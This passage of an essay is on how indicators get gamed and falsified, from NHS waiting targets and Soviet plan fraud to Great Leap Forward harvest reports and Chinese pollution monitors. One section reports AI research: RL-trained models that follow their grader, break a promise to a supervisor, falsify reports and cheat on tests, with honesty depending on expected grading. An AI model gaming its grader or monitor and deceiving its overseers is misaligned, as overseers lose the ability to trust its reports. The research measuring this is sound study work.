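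Nobody audited the data systematically. In 2002, auditors spot-checked 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19, but evidence of deliberate misreporting at only three. Bevan and Hood concluded that between 7 and 33 percent of organisations had gamed the system, depending on the study, and that nobody knew how much of the improvement was real. The two figures come from different kinds of trust and different measures, so they aren't upper and lower estimates of a single rate.

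Patient surveys are one way to check official figures. In 2002–03, 139 of 158 hospital trusts officially saw 90 percent of emergency patients within four hours, but only 69 percent of patients in a survey said they had been seen that quickly. Two years later the official figure was 96 percent and the survey figure 77 percent. The gap suggests that the official figures overstated performance. But the survey figure rose by eight percentage points, and hospitals could not have produced that rise by altering their own records.

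The comparison with Scotland is stronger evidence. In March 2003 almost nobody in England was officially waiting more than a year for planned hospital treatment, against 10 percent of those on the list in Scotland. To test whether the targets had caused the difference, Carol Propper and colleagues compared the change in England with the change in Scotland, which had a similar health service but no such regime. They reported in a 2008 paper that the English policy had reduced long waits. In a 2010 follow-up they looked for the side effects that the multitask model predicts. They found no sign that hospitals had neglected less closely monitored activity, or that patients left hospital in worse health.

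These findings are compatible with the eye hospital case, because a serious failure in one clinic may not show up in national averages. The comparison was of planned hospital treatment, whereas the most widespread alteration of times occurred in ambulance services. The evidence favours a real improvement in hospital waiting times, with some gaming. Nicholas Timmins, who wrote a comparison of the four UK health systems, reached a similar view, and LSE, Bevan's university, quotes his judgement that waits in England fell "sharply and steadily". A minister with only the star ratings could not have known this, because the evidence came from patient surveys, spot checks and comparison with a neighbouring country that did not have the targets.

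### AI models that follow their grader

Developers also judge AI models by indicators, but more intensively. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), a model produces an answer, a *grader* (usually an automated process) scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score is an indicator of what the developers want, and training optimises for it over a huge number of attempts.

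Indicators can fail in two ways. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes *reward-hacking*, in which a model gets a high score through actions its designers didn't intend, from *reward-seeking*, in which it reasons about what would score highly and acts accordingly. A program trained on a boat-racing game spun in circles collecting points, which was reward-hacking even though the program had no concept of a grader. A reward-seeking model might decide not to rig a test only because it expects the grader to notice. Its record would then look the same as that of a model that never considered cheating, because both behaved as intended.

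Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell such models apart. They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards one style of code and users who prefer another. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks that mentioned neither preference. If *R* is the share of answers in style *f*, the basic measure is:

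gap = *R*(grader prefers *f*, users prefer the opposite) − *R*(grader prefers the opposite, users prefer *f*)

A positive gap means that the model's behaviour follows the grader. The grader and users must want different things, because in early trials with only one party's preference, models inferred that the others would want the same thing, and the results could not show whom a model was trying to satisfy. To test the method, the researchers trained models to please a known party. The measure identified that party in most cases, though it did less well with the model trained to please users.

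They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive stages of one RL run without safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions followed the grader more strongly when its preferences conflicted with what users or OpenAI's leadership wanted, or with an invented EU law. Behaviour changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The increase in following the grader was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

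Another experiment was about honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but its task turned out to require it.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise after documents said the grader rewards completing tasks | Broke it after documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

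The late version had already broken its promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it saw any documents, so the documents about task completion did not teach it to lie. The 9 percent figure is striking because it shows that much of the model's honesty depended on what it had learned about the grader. A second test, in which the model had to falsify regulatory reports to succeed, gave the same pattern. Højmark and colleagues count a monitor that watches a deployed model as a kind of grader, so the result is relevant to any company that judges its agents by how often a monitor flags them.

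They also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. For one of these, based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in favour of the grader on short tasks was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For another, based on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

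The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one model, mostly on short tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a small replication done as a course project, applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced the trait. But Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents extensively before the method worked reliably, and they caution that a null result on a new model could reflect a poor set-up. For now, the finding shows that RL can have this effect, but not how often it does.

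A trait can spread during training even if no grader rewards it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains this with the *Price equation* from evolutionary biology. In the equation's simplest form, the change in a trait's average frequency equals the covariance between having the trait and being favoured by selection. Suppose half of a model's answers show some trait, and a round of training makes each of those answers 10 percent more likely and each of the others 10 percent less likely. The trait's share rises from 50 to 55 percent, whether the trait itself earned the higher scores or only occurred alongside whatever did. In the paper's toy model, the reward did not depend on the trait. The trait still spread when it was positively correlated with the quality that earned reward, declined when the correlation was negative, and did not change when no available action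 displayed it. Training thus repeats the regressional mechanism at every step.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a general framework for measuring such pressures, called Trait Selection Decomposition, and tests it on several models and training set-ups. Arguments about why traits spread have so far been mostly qualitative, and the researchers want measurements that can test them. One argument is that varied training favours reward-seeking, because a trick for one kind of coding test helps only on that test, while working out what the grader wants can raise the score on every test. *Physics of RL* explores this with a toy model, which predicts that reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if the training is diverse enough.

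This prediction is awkward for developers, because they normally broaden training to stop a model from relying on a shortcut. Broader training exposes a shortcut if the shortcut fails in some of the new environments. Højmark and colleagues note that a model which correctly anticipates its grader scores well in every environment, so it gets no low scores that would discourage this behaviour.

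## How do false reports travel up a hierarchy?

The person who has to meet a target often writes the report on it too, and can simply enter goods that nobody made. Gaming an indicator usually takes more work. Soviet factories that rolled their sheet metal too thick, for example, still had to produce the metal. Entering false figures is upstream distortion, and adding up the records more carefully won't remove them.

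Soviet officials commonly called false entries in reports *pripiski*, or "add-ons". For decades, Western scholars knew about them mainly from the Soviet press and from émigrés, who tended to say that everybody told small lies and almost nobody risked a large one. In *Forging Success* (2010), the economic historian Mark Harrison checked this claim against Soviet archives that had since opened. He used summaries of 59 trials from a crackdown in 1946–47 and files on 88 proven cases that Communist Party investigators handled between 1943 and 1962.

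| | Trials | Party investigations |
|---|---|---|
| People accused | 163 | 454 |
| Average fraud, as a share of the plan | 25% | 22% |
| Average loss to the state | 124,000 roubles | 1.7 million roubles |
| Average private gain | 80,000 roubles | 171,000 roubles |

These frauds were not small compared with the average monthly wage, which was about 570 roubles in 1946 and 1,000 in 1961. But officials chose which cases to write up, probably favouring serious ones, and only some files give amounts, so the averages describe the larger frauds. Harrison thinks that unreported small frauds outnumbered the reported ones by at least a hundred to one, but he bases this on the ratio of minor to major offences in surveys of misconduct among scientists.

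### Why a lie needs accomplices

Missing the monthly plan by one percentage point could cost a factory director a bonus worth 20 to 50 percent of salary. The director could easily report a false figure, but the buyer would notice the missing goods. Harrison (2016), in *pripiski (plan fraud)*, imagines a steelworks that owes the state 100 tons of steel, reports 100 and delivers 70. The buyer is 30 tons short, and the factories waiting for that steel have reason to complain. The director therefore had to hide the shortfall from the buyer or bring the buyer into the scheme.

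The safest method, which needed no outside help, was to keep a secret stock and draw on it in a bad month. Other managers reported unfinished work as finished and caught up later. On 31 August 1943, Tank Factory 255 in Chelyabinsk reported that it had completed its August plan. It finished that work on 15 September, so at the end of the month it still had 44 percent of the September plan to do. The provincial party secretary knew, and told the director to catch up by 5 October. On 2 October the factory reported that it had completed 100.3 percent of the plan. The minister then congratulated it on winning third prize in a national competition, and workers who knew they hadn't earned the prize began to grumble. Harrison thinks this is probably why the scheme failed.

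Builders in the same city cut quality instead. In the last days of 1960, local leaders accepted as complete 36 apartment blocks that lacked floors, plaster, water and heating. Some had no roof.

The most elaborate schemes were in farming, and they left matching records. In November 1960, officials in the Ovruch district of Ukraine gave collective farms receipts for 2,000 tons of potatoes that the farms would supposedly deliver in spring. The state purchasing office paid 340 roubles a ton, and any farm that failed to deliver had to buy its potatoes back at the shop price of 700 roubles a ton. By spring there were no potatoes, so the farms, which had received 680,000 roubles, paid back 1.4 million. The farms' books showed that they had sold the potatoes, and the purchasing office's books showed that it had bought them and resold them at the planned margin, so an auditor comparing the two would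 have found no discrepancy. The evidence of fraud was in the farms' shrinking bank balances and in the hungry towns that should have received the potatoes.

Schemes of this kind involved more than twelve people on average, compared with five or fewer for the others. Harrison argues that conspiracies of about three to five people best avoided detection, because they were large enough for members to vouch for each other and small enough to keep a secret. He infers this from a shortage of such cases in the files. The shortage is clear in the trial records but much smaller in the party's, so the idea is plausible but not established.

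### Why superiors tolerated it

In July 1946 a secret decree ordered Soviet courts to punish false reporting more harshly. Over the next year they held 160 trials, convicted 242 of the first 249 defendants, and sentenced four people to death. Harrison estimates that each extra accomplice added about five months to the average sentence in a case and more than a year to the ringleader's. The campaign, which was over by the middle of 1947, was tiny by Soviet standards. In 1948 alone, courts jailed more than 300,000 people for at least six years under a new law on theft of socialist property.

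In normal times, offenders had little to fear. Four out of five party investigations ended with a transfer to another post or a milder penalty, such as a reprimand. Investigators considered prosecution in only one in seven cases, and Harrison found no relationship between the size of a fraud and the penalty.

Superiors had good reasons to be lenient with managers who filed false reports. A provincial party chief got credit when local factories met their plans, and experienced managers were hard to replace. The rules were so demanding that even loyal managers had to break some of them, and investigators often could not tell whether a manager had lied for personal gain or to protect the plan. Superiors could also hold on to evidence of guilt to make a subordinate easier to control. Whistleblowers faced retaliation from the colleagues and bosses they had exposed, even though national leaders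 praised them.

Sometimes the plan was impossible, and punishing a lie meant admitting that the plan was a mistake. At the end of 1958 Khrushchev launched a drive to match American meat consumption per head by 1965, which meant raising deliveries from 8 million tons a year to more than 20 million. Aleksei Larionov, the party chief of Ryazan province, made ambitious promises, and other provinces copied him. Farms slaughtered their herds, and officials counted the same meat several times as it passed between provinces. A province could fill its quota by buying from its neighbours only if they weren't trying to do the same. The scandal broke in January 1961, and Larionov shot himself. Harrison argues that the lies did less harm than meeting the target honestly, which would have meant slaughtering even more animals.

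Harrison's party files show three waves of fraud by Soviet managers. In years with more cases, the average case was also larger. A crackdown should have brought in smaller offences and lowered the average, so Harrison concludes that the waves came from changes in fraud rather than in policing. In 1956 Nove had suggested that managers cheated about equally every year, which would make reported output too high but its growth rate right. Given the waves, reported growth over decades may still be roughly right, but the change from one year to the next could be badly wrong.

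### Grain reports in the Great Leap Forward

False reporting did far more damage in China. In November 1957 Mao Zedong, the leader of the Communist Party, declared that the country would overtake Britain in fifteen years. Over the following months he forced senior colleagues who had urged caution to confess their errors, and promoted enthusiasts. The Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, put peasants into huge communes and moved about 41 million farm workers into other jobs, many in steel and other heavy industry.

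In 1958, Chinese officials competed to report miraculous harvests, a practice they called "launching sputniks" after the Soviet satellite. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) traces how the claims grew. On 8 June, a commune in Henan province claimed a record wheat yield of about 15 tonnes per hectare. By late September, Qinghai province was claiming more than four times as much. The record claimed for rice rose from about 25 tonnes per hectare in July to about 450 in September, dozens of times what a good modern field produces.

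All 22 Chinese provinces in the data exaggerated their 1958 harvests. Shandong reported 50 million tonnes when it had about 12 million. Jilin exaggerated least, by 13 percent. Together the provinces reported about 417 million tonnes, more than double the 186 million they had harvested.

An invented example shows how modest lies can add up to a large one. Suppose a district harvests 100 tonnes, and officials at each of five levels add 10 percent before passing the figure on. The centre receives a report of:

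100 × 1.1⁵ ≈ 161 tonnes

Suppose a district harvests 100 tonnes of grain and each of five levels of officials adds 10 percent to the figure before passing it up, so that the central government receives a report of 161 tonnes. The government takes 30 percent of the reported amount, or 48 tonnes, and expects 70 percent of the crop to remain in the district, but only 52 tonnes remain. If the next harvest falls to 85 tonnes and the report stays at 161, the same levy leaves 37. To turn 186 million tonnes into 417 million, each of five levels would have had to add about 18 percent.

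In 1967 the economist Oliver Williamson used the same arithmetic to explain why firms can't grow without limit. If each level of management carries out a fraction α of what its superiors intend, αⁿ is left after *n* levels. At 90 percent per level, 59 percent is left after five levels. Honest mistakes build up more slowly than lies that all point the same way. If each of the five levels made a random error of about 10 percent in either direction, the final figure would typically be off by about 22 percent, and it would be too low about as often as too high.

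### Why didn't the centre discount the reports?

An overseer who knows that officials exaggerate can mark their figures down. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out what happens when both sides understand this, in a study of *cheap talk*, meaning statements that are free to make and that the listener can't check.

Suppose a harvest is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the official always wants the centre to act as if the harvest were 10 higher than it is. The centre can't believe an exact figure, because the official would add 10 if the centre trusted it, and 20 if the centre subtracted 10. The centre can believe only vague messages, and in this case there can be at most two, "below 30" and "above 30". It treats the first as 15 and the second as 65, the middle of each range. An official with a harvest of exactly 30 would like the centre to act on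 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so either message suits him equally. Officials with smaller harvests prefer the first message and those with larger harvests prefer the second, so both groups tell the truth.

Messages can be more precise when the two sides' interests are closer. If the official wants to add only 1, seven different messages are possible, but if the official wants to add 25 or more, the centre learns nothing from the report. The model covers only one report, and the incentives may change if the official's career also depends on next year's report.

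In the model, a centre that understands the official's motives loses detail but is not wrong on average. Fan and colleagues point out that the same is true in Canice Prendergast's 1993 model of "yes men". The leaders in Beijing tried to correct for exaggeration. In November 1958, Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier in charge of agriculture, allowed for inflated reports and put the harvest at 425 million tonnes, with 375 million guaranteed, when the actual figure was about 200 million. Fan and colleagues blame the overestimate on wishful thinking, which neither model includes.

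Such figures led the government to worry about a surplus, so it cut the area sown with grain from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959. The harvest fell by 15 percent that year, but the state took at least 10 percent more grain from the countryside than the year before, and net exports rose to 4.2 million tonnes. Fan and colleagues estimate that about 4 million people died of the famine in 1959, 10 million in 1960 and 2 million in 1961. Other estimates of the total range from 16.5 million to 45 million.

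Few sources remained that could contradict the reports. The government had closed private grain markets, so prices could not rise to signal a shortage. Newspapers reported the miracle harvests, and officials staged what visiting leaders saw. The head of the national statistics bureau, Xue Muqiao, advised provincial statisticians to report whatever pleased their local leaders but to keep the true figures in case the central government asked for them later. In Xinyang, one of the worst-hit prefectures, the local party had the post office hold back more than 12,000 letters asking for help, as Scott recounts in a review essay for the London Review of Books.

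In the summer of 1959, China's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap Forward at a party meeting in Lushan. Mao denounced him and his allies as an "anti-party clique", and leaders who had shared Peng's doubts went along with Mao. Local officials kept reporting high yields.

### Inferring what each level knew

Fan and colleagues inferred what leaders knew in 1959 from what each level of government did with grain. The central government decided how much grain each province sent elsewhere. From 1958, provincial officials decided how much of the grain collected in their province went back to hungry villages. If the central government knew about the famine, the worst-hit provinces should have had to send away less. If provincial officials knew, those provinces should have returned more to their villages.

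The researchers used data from 1954 to 1966 and estimated, in simplified form:

*y*ᵢₜ = βₜ × *F*ᵢₜ + controls + province effect + year effect

Here *y* is the grain that province *i* sent away, or returned to its villages, in year *t*, compared with its average for 1955–57. *F* measures the severity of the famine, which in the table is the drop in the province's harvest. The coefficient βₜ can vary by year and shows how strongly grain movements responded to that severity. The controls include population, rainfall and the amount of grain the state collected.

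| Year | Change in grain sent away, per 100 tonnes of lost harvest | Change in grain returned to villages, per 100 tonnes of lost harvest |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | −28 | +22 |
| 1956 | −29 | +26 |
| 1958 | −3 (not significant) | +13 |
| 1959 | +4 (not significant) | +15 |
| 1960 | −4 (not significant) | +11 |
| 1961 | −12 | +5 |

After the floods of 1954 and 1956, the central government took less from the provinces that had lost crops. It did not do so in 1959 and 1960, although provincial officials were already sending extra grain to their villages. Systematic relief through transfers between provinces appears only in 1961, about two years after the famine had spread across the country. When severity is measured by deaths or missing births instead of crop losses, the harder-hit provinces sent away more grain in 1959.

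There is strong evidence that provincial officials knew, but the evidence that the centre didn't is weaker because it is inferred from the centre's failure to act. The 1958 reform that gave provinces control over local grain also fixed their transfers to the centre at amounts based on 1957. A government bound by those amounts might have failed to respond even with accurate reports. Fan and colleagues mention in a footnote that a few local officials reported shortages in 1959. The centre told them to solve the problem themselves, and months later they replied that it was under control.

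If false reports were the main cause, the remedy was information that did not pass through people whose careers depended on it. It could come from market prices, a free press, inspectors from elsewhere or instruments. Mao eventually sought such information by asking his bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw. Liu Shaoqi, the party's second-ranking leader, grasped the scale of the disaster only after spending two months in his home province in early 1961. Xue's advice suggests that a safe way of asking provincial statisticians for their private figures might have revealed some of the truth much earlier.

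### Could honest reports have prevented it?

Another explanation for the famine doesn't depend on anyone having lied. In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) calculate that after the state had taken its share of the 1959 harvest, the countryside still had about 2,300 calories per person per day. They estimate that about 800 were needed to prevent mass death. The food must therefore have been very unevenly distributed. Oddly, provinces that produced more grain per person had higher death rates.

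Their explanation is that the state set each region's quota in advance, from past harvests, and could not easily change it when a harvest failed. An earlier version of the study, Meng, Qian and Yared (2010), illustrates this with two farming regions and a city, each needing 100 tons of food. The government expects 216 tons from region A and 144 from region B, and plans to leave each of the three places with 120. It therefore takes 96 tons from A and 24 from B, whatever the harvest. Then both regions' harvests fall 20 percent below normal. The last row of the table extends their example to a case where officials in both regions deliberately overstate the expected harvest by 10 percent.

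| | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 216 | 144 | 0 |
| Harvest in the bad year | 180 | 120 | 0 |
| Food left after the fixed quota | 84 | 96 | 120 |
| Food left if officials had exaggerated | 74 | 94 | 132 |

The more productive region goes hungriest even when everybody is honest, because it loses more grain in absolute terms while its quota stays the same. Exaggerated harvest reports make the hunger worse, and Meng and colleagues list false reporting among the factors that could have done so. They estimate that rigid quotas explain 32 to 43 percent of the deaths. To guard against false data, they repeated the analysis with their own harvest estimates, based on weather, land and population.

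Fan and colleagues reply that the system had not been rigid before. When floods hit Hubei in 1954, the state cut its procurement there from 1.95 million to 1.5 million tonnes and sent grain in. They argue that the system failed to adjust in 1959 because it lacked information, not flexibility. This is good evidence that rigidity was not a permanent feature of Chinese planning, but the system could still have become more rigid in 1958. That year the government also began to base procurement on estimates of the coming harvest. An exaggerated estimate could then become a fixed quota, in which case false reports and rigidity would both have contributed.

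The calorie figures are also open to some doubt. In the review article *Great Leap into Famine*, the famine historian Cormac Ó Gráda (2011) warns that the standard figure historians use for the 1958 harvest may include some of the exaggeration in reports from the Leap, and may count unhusked grain. If so, less food was available and planners had a smaller margin for error.

If rigid quotas were the main problem, better reporting would have saved few people unless somebody could also change the quotas. A levy set as a share of the measured harvest would adjust automatically, though it would make honest measurement even more important. Grain reserves that local officials could legally open would have helped even if no report reached the centre.

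### Did Mao know?

The historian Frank Dikötter argues that the centre was not deceived. In *Mao's Great Leap to Famine* (International Herald Tribune, 2010), he writes that Mao received many reports from the countryside, knew about the horror and demanded still more grain. He cites the minutes of a secret meeting in Shanghai in March 1959, before most of the deaths, at which Mao ordered the party to procure up to a third of the grain and said it was "better to let half of the people die" so that the rest could eat their fill. Some historians read this as a metaphor about cancelling half of the industrial projects under discussion so that workers could finish the others.

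Ó Gráda finds support for a different conclusion in Dikötter's own book. Mao's doctor doubted that Mao really knew what was happening, and Mao was "visibly shaken" when he saw detailed reports from Xinyang in October 1960. Ó Gráda blames Mao for "reckless miscalculation and culpable ignorance", which he distinguishes from knowingly starving millions. According to ChinaFile's *The Worst Man-Made Catastrophe, Ever*, much of Dikötter's evidence comes from local officials' reports and from teams that the central government sent out late. These documents prove that people recorded the famine, but not that Mao had read about it in 1959.

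The claim that local officials deceived the centre also deserves suspicion, because it suited the centre. Meng and colleagues note that the central government blamed local leaders for exaggerating harvests. Fan and colleagues' strongest evidence of deception is the cut in sown area, since a leader who wanted as much grain as possible would hardly have planted less if he knew grain was scarce. But the government made that cut in response to the reported harvest of 1958, so it shows that leaders believed in a surplus at the time. It is much weaker evidence of what they believed in early 1960, when most of the victims died.

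Scott's essay offers a more convincing account of Mao's state of mind. Mao believed absurd harvest figures in August 1958, but he also suspected that his ministers were hiding bad news and repeatedly urged officials to speak honestly. He praised some who did, as long as they didn't threaten his leadership. When grain deliveries fell short, he concluded that peasants were concealing their crops. Some were, because they were starving. The exaggerated reports hid the shortage and also gave Mao a reason to dismiss evidence of it, since anyone who believed in a record harvest would take empty granaries as a sign of theft. The party responded with a campaign to find the hidden grain.

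Most likely, Mao knew of serious shortages by 1959, did not know how many people were dying until late 1960, and had made it dangerous to tell him. In that case, a new source of information would have helped only if he could not punish the people providing it. If Dikötter is right that Mao knew and continued anyway, no report to Mao would have been enough, and the information would have had to reach people who could stop him.

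Li Xiannian, then the vice-premier in charge of economic planning, later said that local officials commonly took grain from local granaries without telling the central government. If the leaders didn't know about the famine, they could have learned of it a year or more earlier from accurate stock figures. But if Mao knew and wanted more grain anyway, he would have learned from the same figures where to find it.

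## Did computers and sensors give the centre a truer picture?

Automatic measurement can avoid relying on officials who falsify reports to protect their careers, as happened in China during the Great Leap Forward. Governments and companies have tried it many times since the 1960s. Machines have helped most where they measured what the overseer cared about and the people being monitored could not interfere with them, and least where they processed those people's reports faster.

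### Rating the hamlets of South Vietnam

In October 1966 Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, asked the CIA for a way to measure "pacification", the campaign to bring the South Vietnamese countryside under government control. According to *Computing War Narratives* (Young, 2017), the agency got the order on a Monday and had McNamara's approval by Friday. The result was the Hamlet Evaluation System, which ran from 1967 to 1973. Every month about 220 American district advisers rated more than 12,000 hamlets, and IBM computers in Saigon turned the ratings into about 90,000 pages of maps, charts and tables.

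An adviser graded each hamlet from A to E on eighteen indicators. Half concerned security, such as guerrilla activity and the hamlet's defences, and half concerned development, such as clinics, schools and public works. An A counted for five points and an E for one, and the average gave the hamlet's overall grade. Officials in Washington then added up the population of all hamlets graded A, B or C and presented it as the percentage of people who were "relatively secure".

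That percentage could mislead even if every grade was right. A hamlet with a D on all nine security indicators and a B on all nine development indicators averaged (9 × 2 + 9 × 4) / 18 = 3, which is a C. Its people counted as relatively secure because they had a good school and clinic.

The grades rested on thin evidence. The US Army commissioned *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968) from the Simulmatics Corporation, whose researchers interviewed advisers in 40 districts in 1967. They found that three quarters of the advisers used the Vietnamese district chief as a source, and he worked for the government whose progress they were measuring. In 70 percent of districts, advisers said their only sources besides their own observation were Vietnamese. More than half of the advisers spoke no Vietnamese, and a third visited fewer than 60 percent of their hamlets. One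 adviser spent 45 minutes a month filling in the forms, and another spent 40 hours.

To check the ratings, Vietnamese students interviewed 543 residents and 66 officials in 106 hamlets, and analysts converted the answers into grades on the same scale. The table shows the correlation between these grades and the advisers' own, where 1 means the two sets rose and fell together exactly and 0 means they were unrelated.

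| Source of the comparison grade | Overall | Security | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlet chiefs | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Analysts, using all the interviews | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Residents | 0.07 | not available | not available |

Pool and colleagues concluded that the system was "basically sound" for the country as a whole and for areas down to the district, and reasonably reliable for trends in security. They did not think it was good enough to judge individual indicators in a single hamlet. As partial evidence for their conclusions, they cited the finding that advisers came within one letter grade of the residents' view in 69 percent of hamlets. But most hamlets had a B or a C, and the study itself calculated that chance alone would have produced 67 percent.

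The interviews were also an imperfect yardstick. Each comparison grade contained errors of its own, which lowers the correlation even if the adviser was right, and the researchers were careful to say that they were testing whether observers agreed and not whether any of them was correct. They also left out every hamlet with an E and every hamlet under Vietcong control, because it was too dangerous to go there. So nobody tested the ratings in the places where an adviser was least likely to have been. (Young adds that Ithiel de Sola Pool, who directed the study and had founded Simulmatics, had worked on earlier pacification programmes and was hardly an independent judge.)

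### When the ratings became targets

The study found little sign of pressure on advisers in 1967. Only one said that his ratings took account of what his superior would accept, and officers at province level denied using the ratings to judge advisers. Pool and colleagues warned that, as the report became more prominent, superiors might start to treat a rising score as proof of good work, and they recommended rewarding candour instead. They also wanted advisers to put an asterisk beside any grade that had changed only because the adviser had changed his mind about the hamlet. Without such a mark, a new adviser's correction of an old mistake would look on the dashboard like a sudden gain or loss in the war.

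Senior commanders later set goals for improving the ratings. Young describes a 1969 inquiry by Congressman John Tunney in which an adviser recalled downgrading four hamlets. The adviser received cables from Saigon demanding an explanation and spent the next couple of weeks justifying himself. "It may be a long time in hell before I downgrade another hamlet," he said. Advisers apparently faced no such trouble for upgrading a hamlet. In 1972 the system's own review committee noted an "unexpected, extraordinary upgrading of hamlets", including long-term enemy strongholds.

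The computers let an official in Saigon get any breakdown of the ratings quickly, but they could not remove this distortion. Few officers closer to the fighting used the output. Some told the Simulmatics team that the maps were too small and the rating scheme too complicated, and some didn't trust the ratings.

Later verdicts on the system are mostly harsh. In 2012 Ben Connable, a RAND Corporation analyst and former Marine officer, published a study of wartime measurement that covered Vietnam and Afghanistan. According to a review of the book, Strategic Studies Quarterly's *Embracing the Fog of War*, he criticised what was counted, how accurately it was counted and how leaders used the results. He mainly argues that counterinsurgency depends on local conditions, so a central assessment built from totals works against the strategy it is meant to guide. The reviewer imagines two hamlets with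 identical statistics, both with a rise in roadside bombs. Even accurate counts would not show that the enemy was making a last effort before fleeing one hamlet but moving into the other. Mushen and Schroden (2014), in *Are We Winning?*, a history of such assessments, say that by the end of the Vietnam War American leaders had dismissed the whole process as invalid and useless.

That dismissal seems too sweeping. Decades later, the political scientists Stathis Kalyvas and Matthew Kocher used the ratings to study killings of civilians. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* reports that the violence varied with how much territorial control each side had, as existing theory predicted. Invented ratings would be unlikely to produce that pattern. The security grades probably did distinguish safer hamlets from more dangerous ones, which is useful to a researcher comparing thousands of places. They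 were a much poorer guide to whether the war was going well, because a general upward drift in the grades would distort that judgement.

### Automatic air monitors in China

Chinese cities once reported their own air quality, and the central government counted their "blue sky days", on which a pollution index stayed below a fixed limit. The economists Dalia Ghanem and Junjie Zhang showed in 2014 that suspiciously many days fell just under the limit, much like the English ambulance times that bunched just before eight minutes. When the government declared a "war on pollution" in 2013, it needed figures it could trust, so it built a national network of nearly 1,500 automatic stations in 367 cities.

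Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used the changeover to measure how much the old reports had hidden. Cities automated on different days, and the researchers compared reported pollution just before and just after each switch. Economists call this a *regression discontinuity design*. In simplified form:

reported pollution = smooth trend + *τ* × (1 after automation, 0 before) + error

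Weather and industry can change air quality from week to week, but pollution is unlikely to rise sharply on the same day that a city changes its monitoring equipment. A jump on that day therefore measures a change in reporting. Across 654 such comparisons, reported concentrations of PM10, particles small enough to breathe in, rose by 35 percent immediately and stayed up. If the new figures were accurate, the old system had reported 100 units for every 135 in the air, leaving out about a quarter of the pollution.

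The working-paper version by Greenstone and colleagues adds that poorer cities and more polluted ones had hidden more pollution. This had misled residents as well as the central government. After automation, people searched online more for face masks and air filters, which suggests they had bought too few before.

Machines worked here because they replaced the local record, the second link in the chain, so no official had to write the number down. In Vietnam, the computers only aggregated judgements that advisers had already made.

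### How cities won back some control

Some officials who could no longer change the pollution readings directly manipulated the air around the sensors instead. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) describes staff spraying water near the stations to lower particle readings. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers, sometimes removing it when the readings became implausibly low and putting it back when pollution rose. City leaders' careers depended partly on these readings, and city environmental bureaus ran the stations.

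From 2016, the central government took the stations away from the cities and handed them to six private firms. Each firm got stations scattered over several provinces, and the ministry in Beijing covered the operating costs so that no city paid the firm that monitored it. But cities also buy monitoring equipment and services for their own use, and nothing stopped them from buying from that same firm.

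Many did so. Fisman and colleagues compared each city's dealings with its assigned firm and with the other five. After the reform, a city's probability of contracting with its assigned firm in a given quarter rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 percent. The effect came from cities whose leaders would be 57 or younger at the next national congress and could still hope for promotion. The researchers found no effect among leaders who would be 58 or older and could no longer hope for it.

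After a city signed such a contract, pollution readings from the firm's stations fell, but satellite estimates for the same places did not change. Factories within 15 kilometres of a station were also penalised less often for air pollution. A rough calculation suggests that collusion cancelled between 65 and 130 percent of the reform's improvement in these cities. The cities that signed were not chosen at random and tended to be more polluted, so the range is only a rough guide to the size of the effect.

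The satellites are less precise than a good ground station, but local officials can't tamper with them. However, the most detailed satellite-based maps of Chinese pollution combine images with readings from ground stations, so part of the error in a false reading would carry over into the map. Fisman and colleagues therefore used coarser satellite data that excluded station readings, even though it had more random error.

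### Testing growth figures against lights at night

Satellite data can also help check figures that no sensor measures directly. Richer places generally give off more light at night, and US military weather satellites recorded that light for decades. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), the economist Luis Martínez compared this light with the growth figures governments reported.

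Suppose that in every country true growth equals *β* times the growth in lights, and that autocracies multiply their true growth by 1 + *σ* before publishing it:

reported growth in democracies = *β* × growth in lights

reported growth in autocracies = (1 + *σ*) × *β* × growth in lights

Dividing the second slope by the first gives 1 + *σ*, so a researcher can estimate the exaggeration without knowing any country's true growth. For example, if the slopes were 0.300 and 0.405, *σ* would be 0.35. Martínez estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent, so true growth of 3 percent would be reported as about 4 percent.

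The assumption that *β* is the same everywhere is the weak point. An autocracy's GDP might really rise more for the same increase in light, perhaps because it has different industries. Martínez controlled for many such differences, including economic structure and the quality of statistical offices, and the gap remained. It was also larger when governments had more reason to exaggerate, and it appeared in the parts of GDP that rely on the government's own information and are hard for outsiders to verify. Different industries would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

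The method works on large groups of countries over many years, but light is too loosely related to income to prove that a government falsified a single year's figure. Light would also become a less useful measure if lenders began to judge countries by it, because a government could leave street lamps on to make incomes look higher.

### The valve at Three Mile Island

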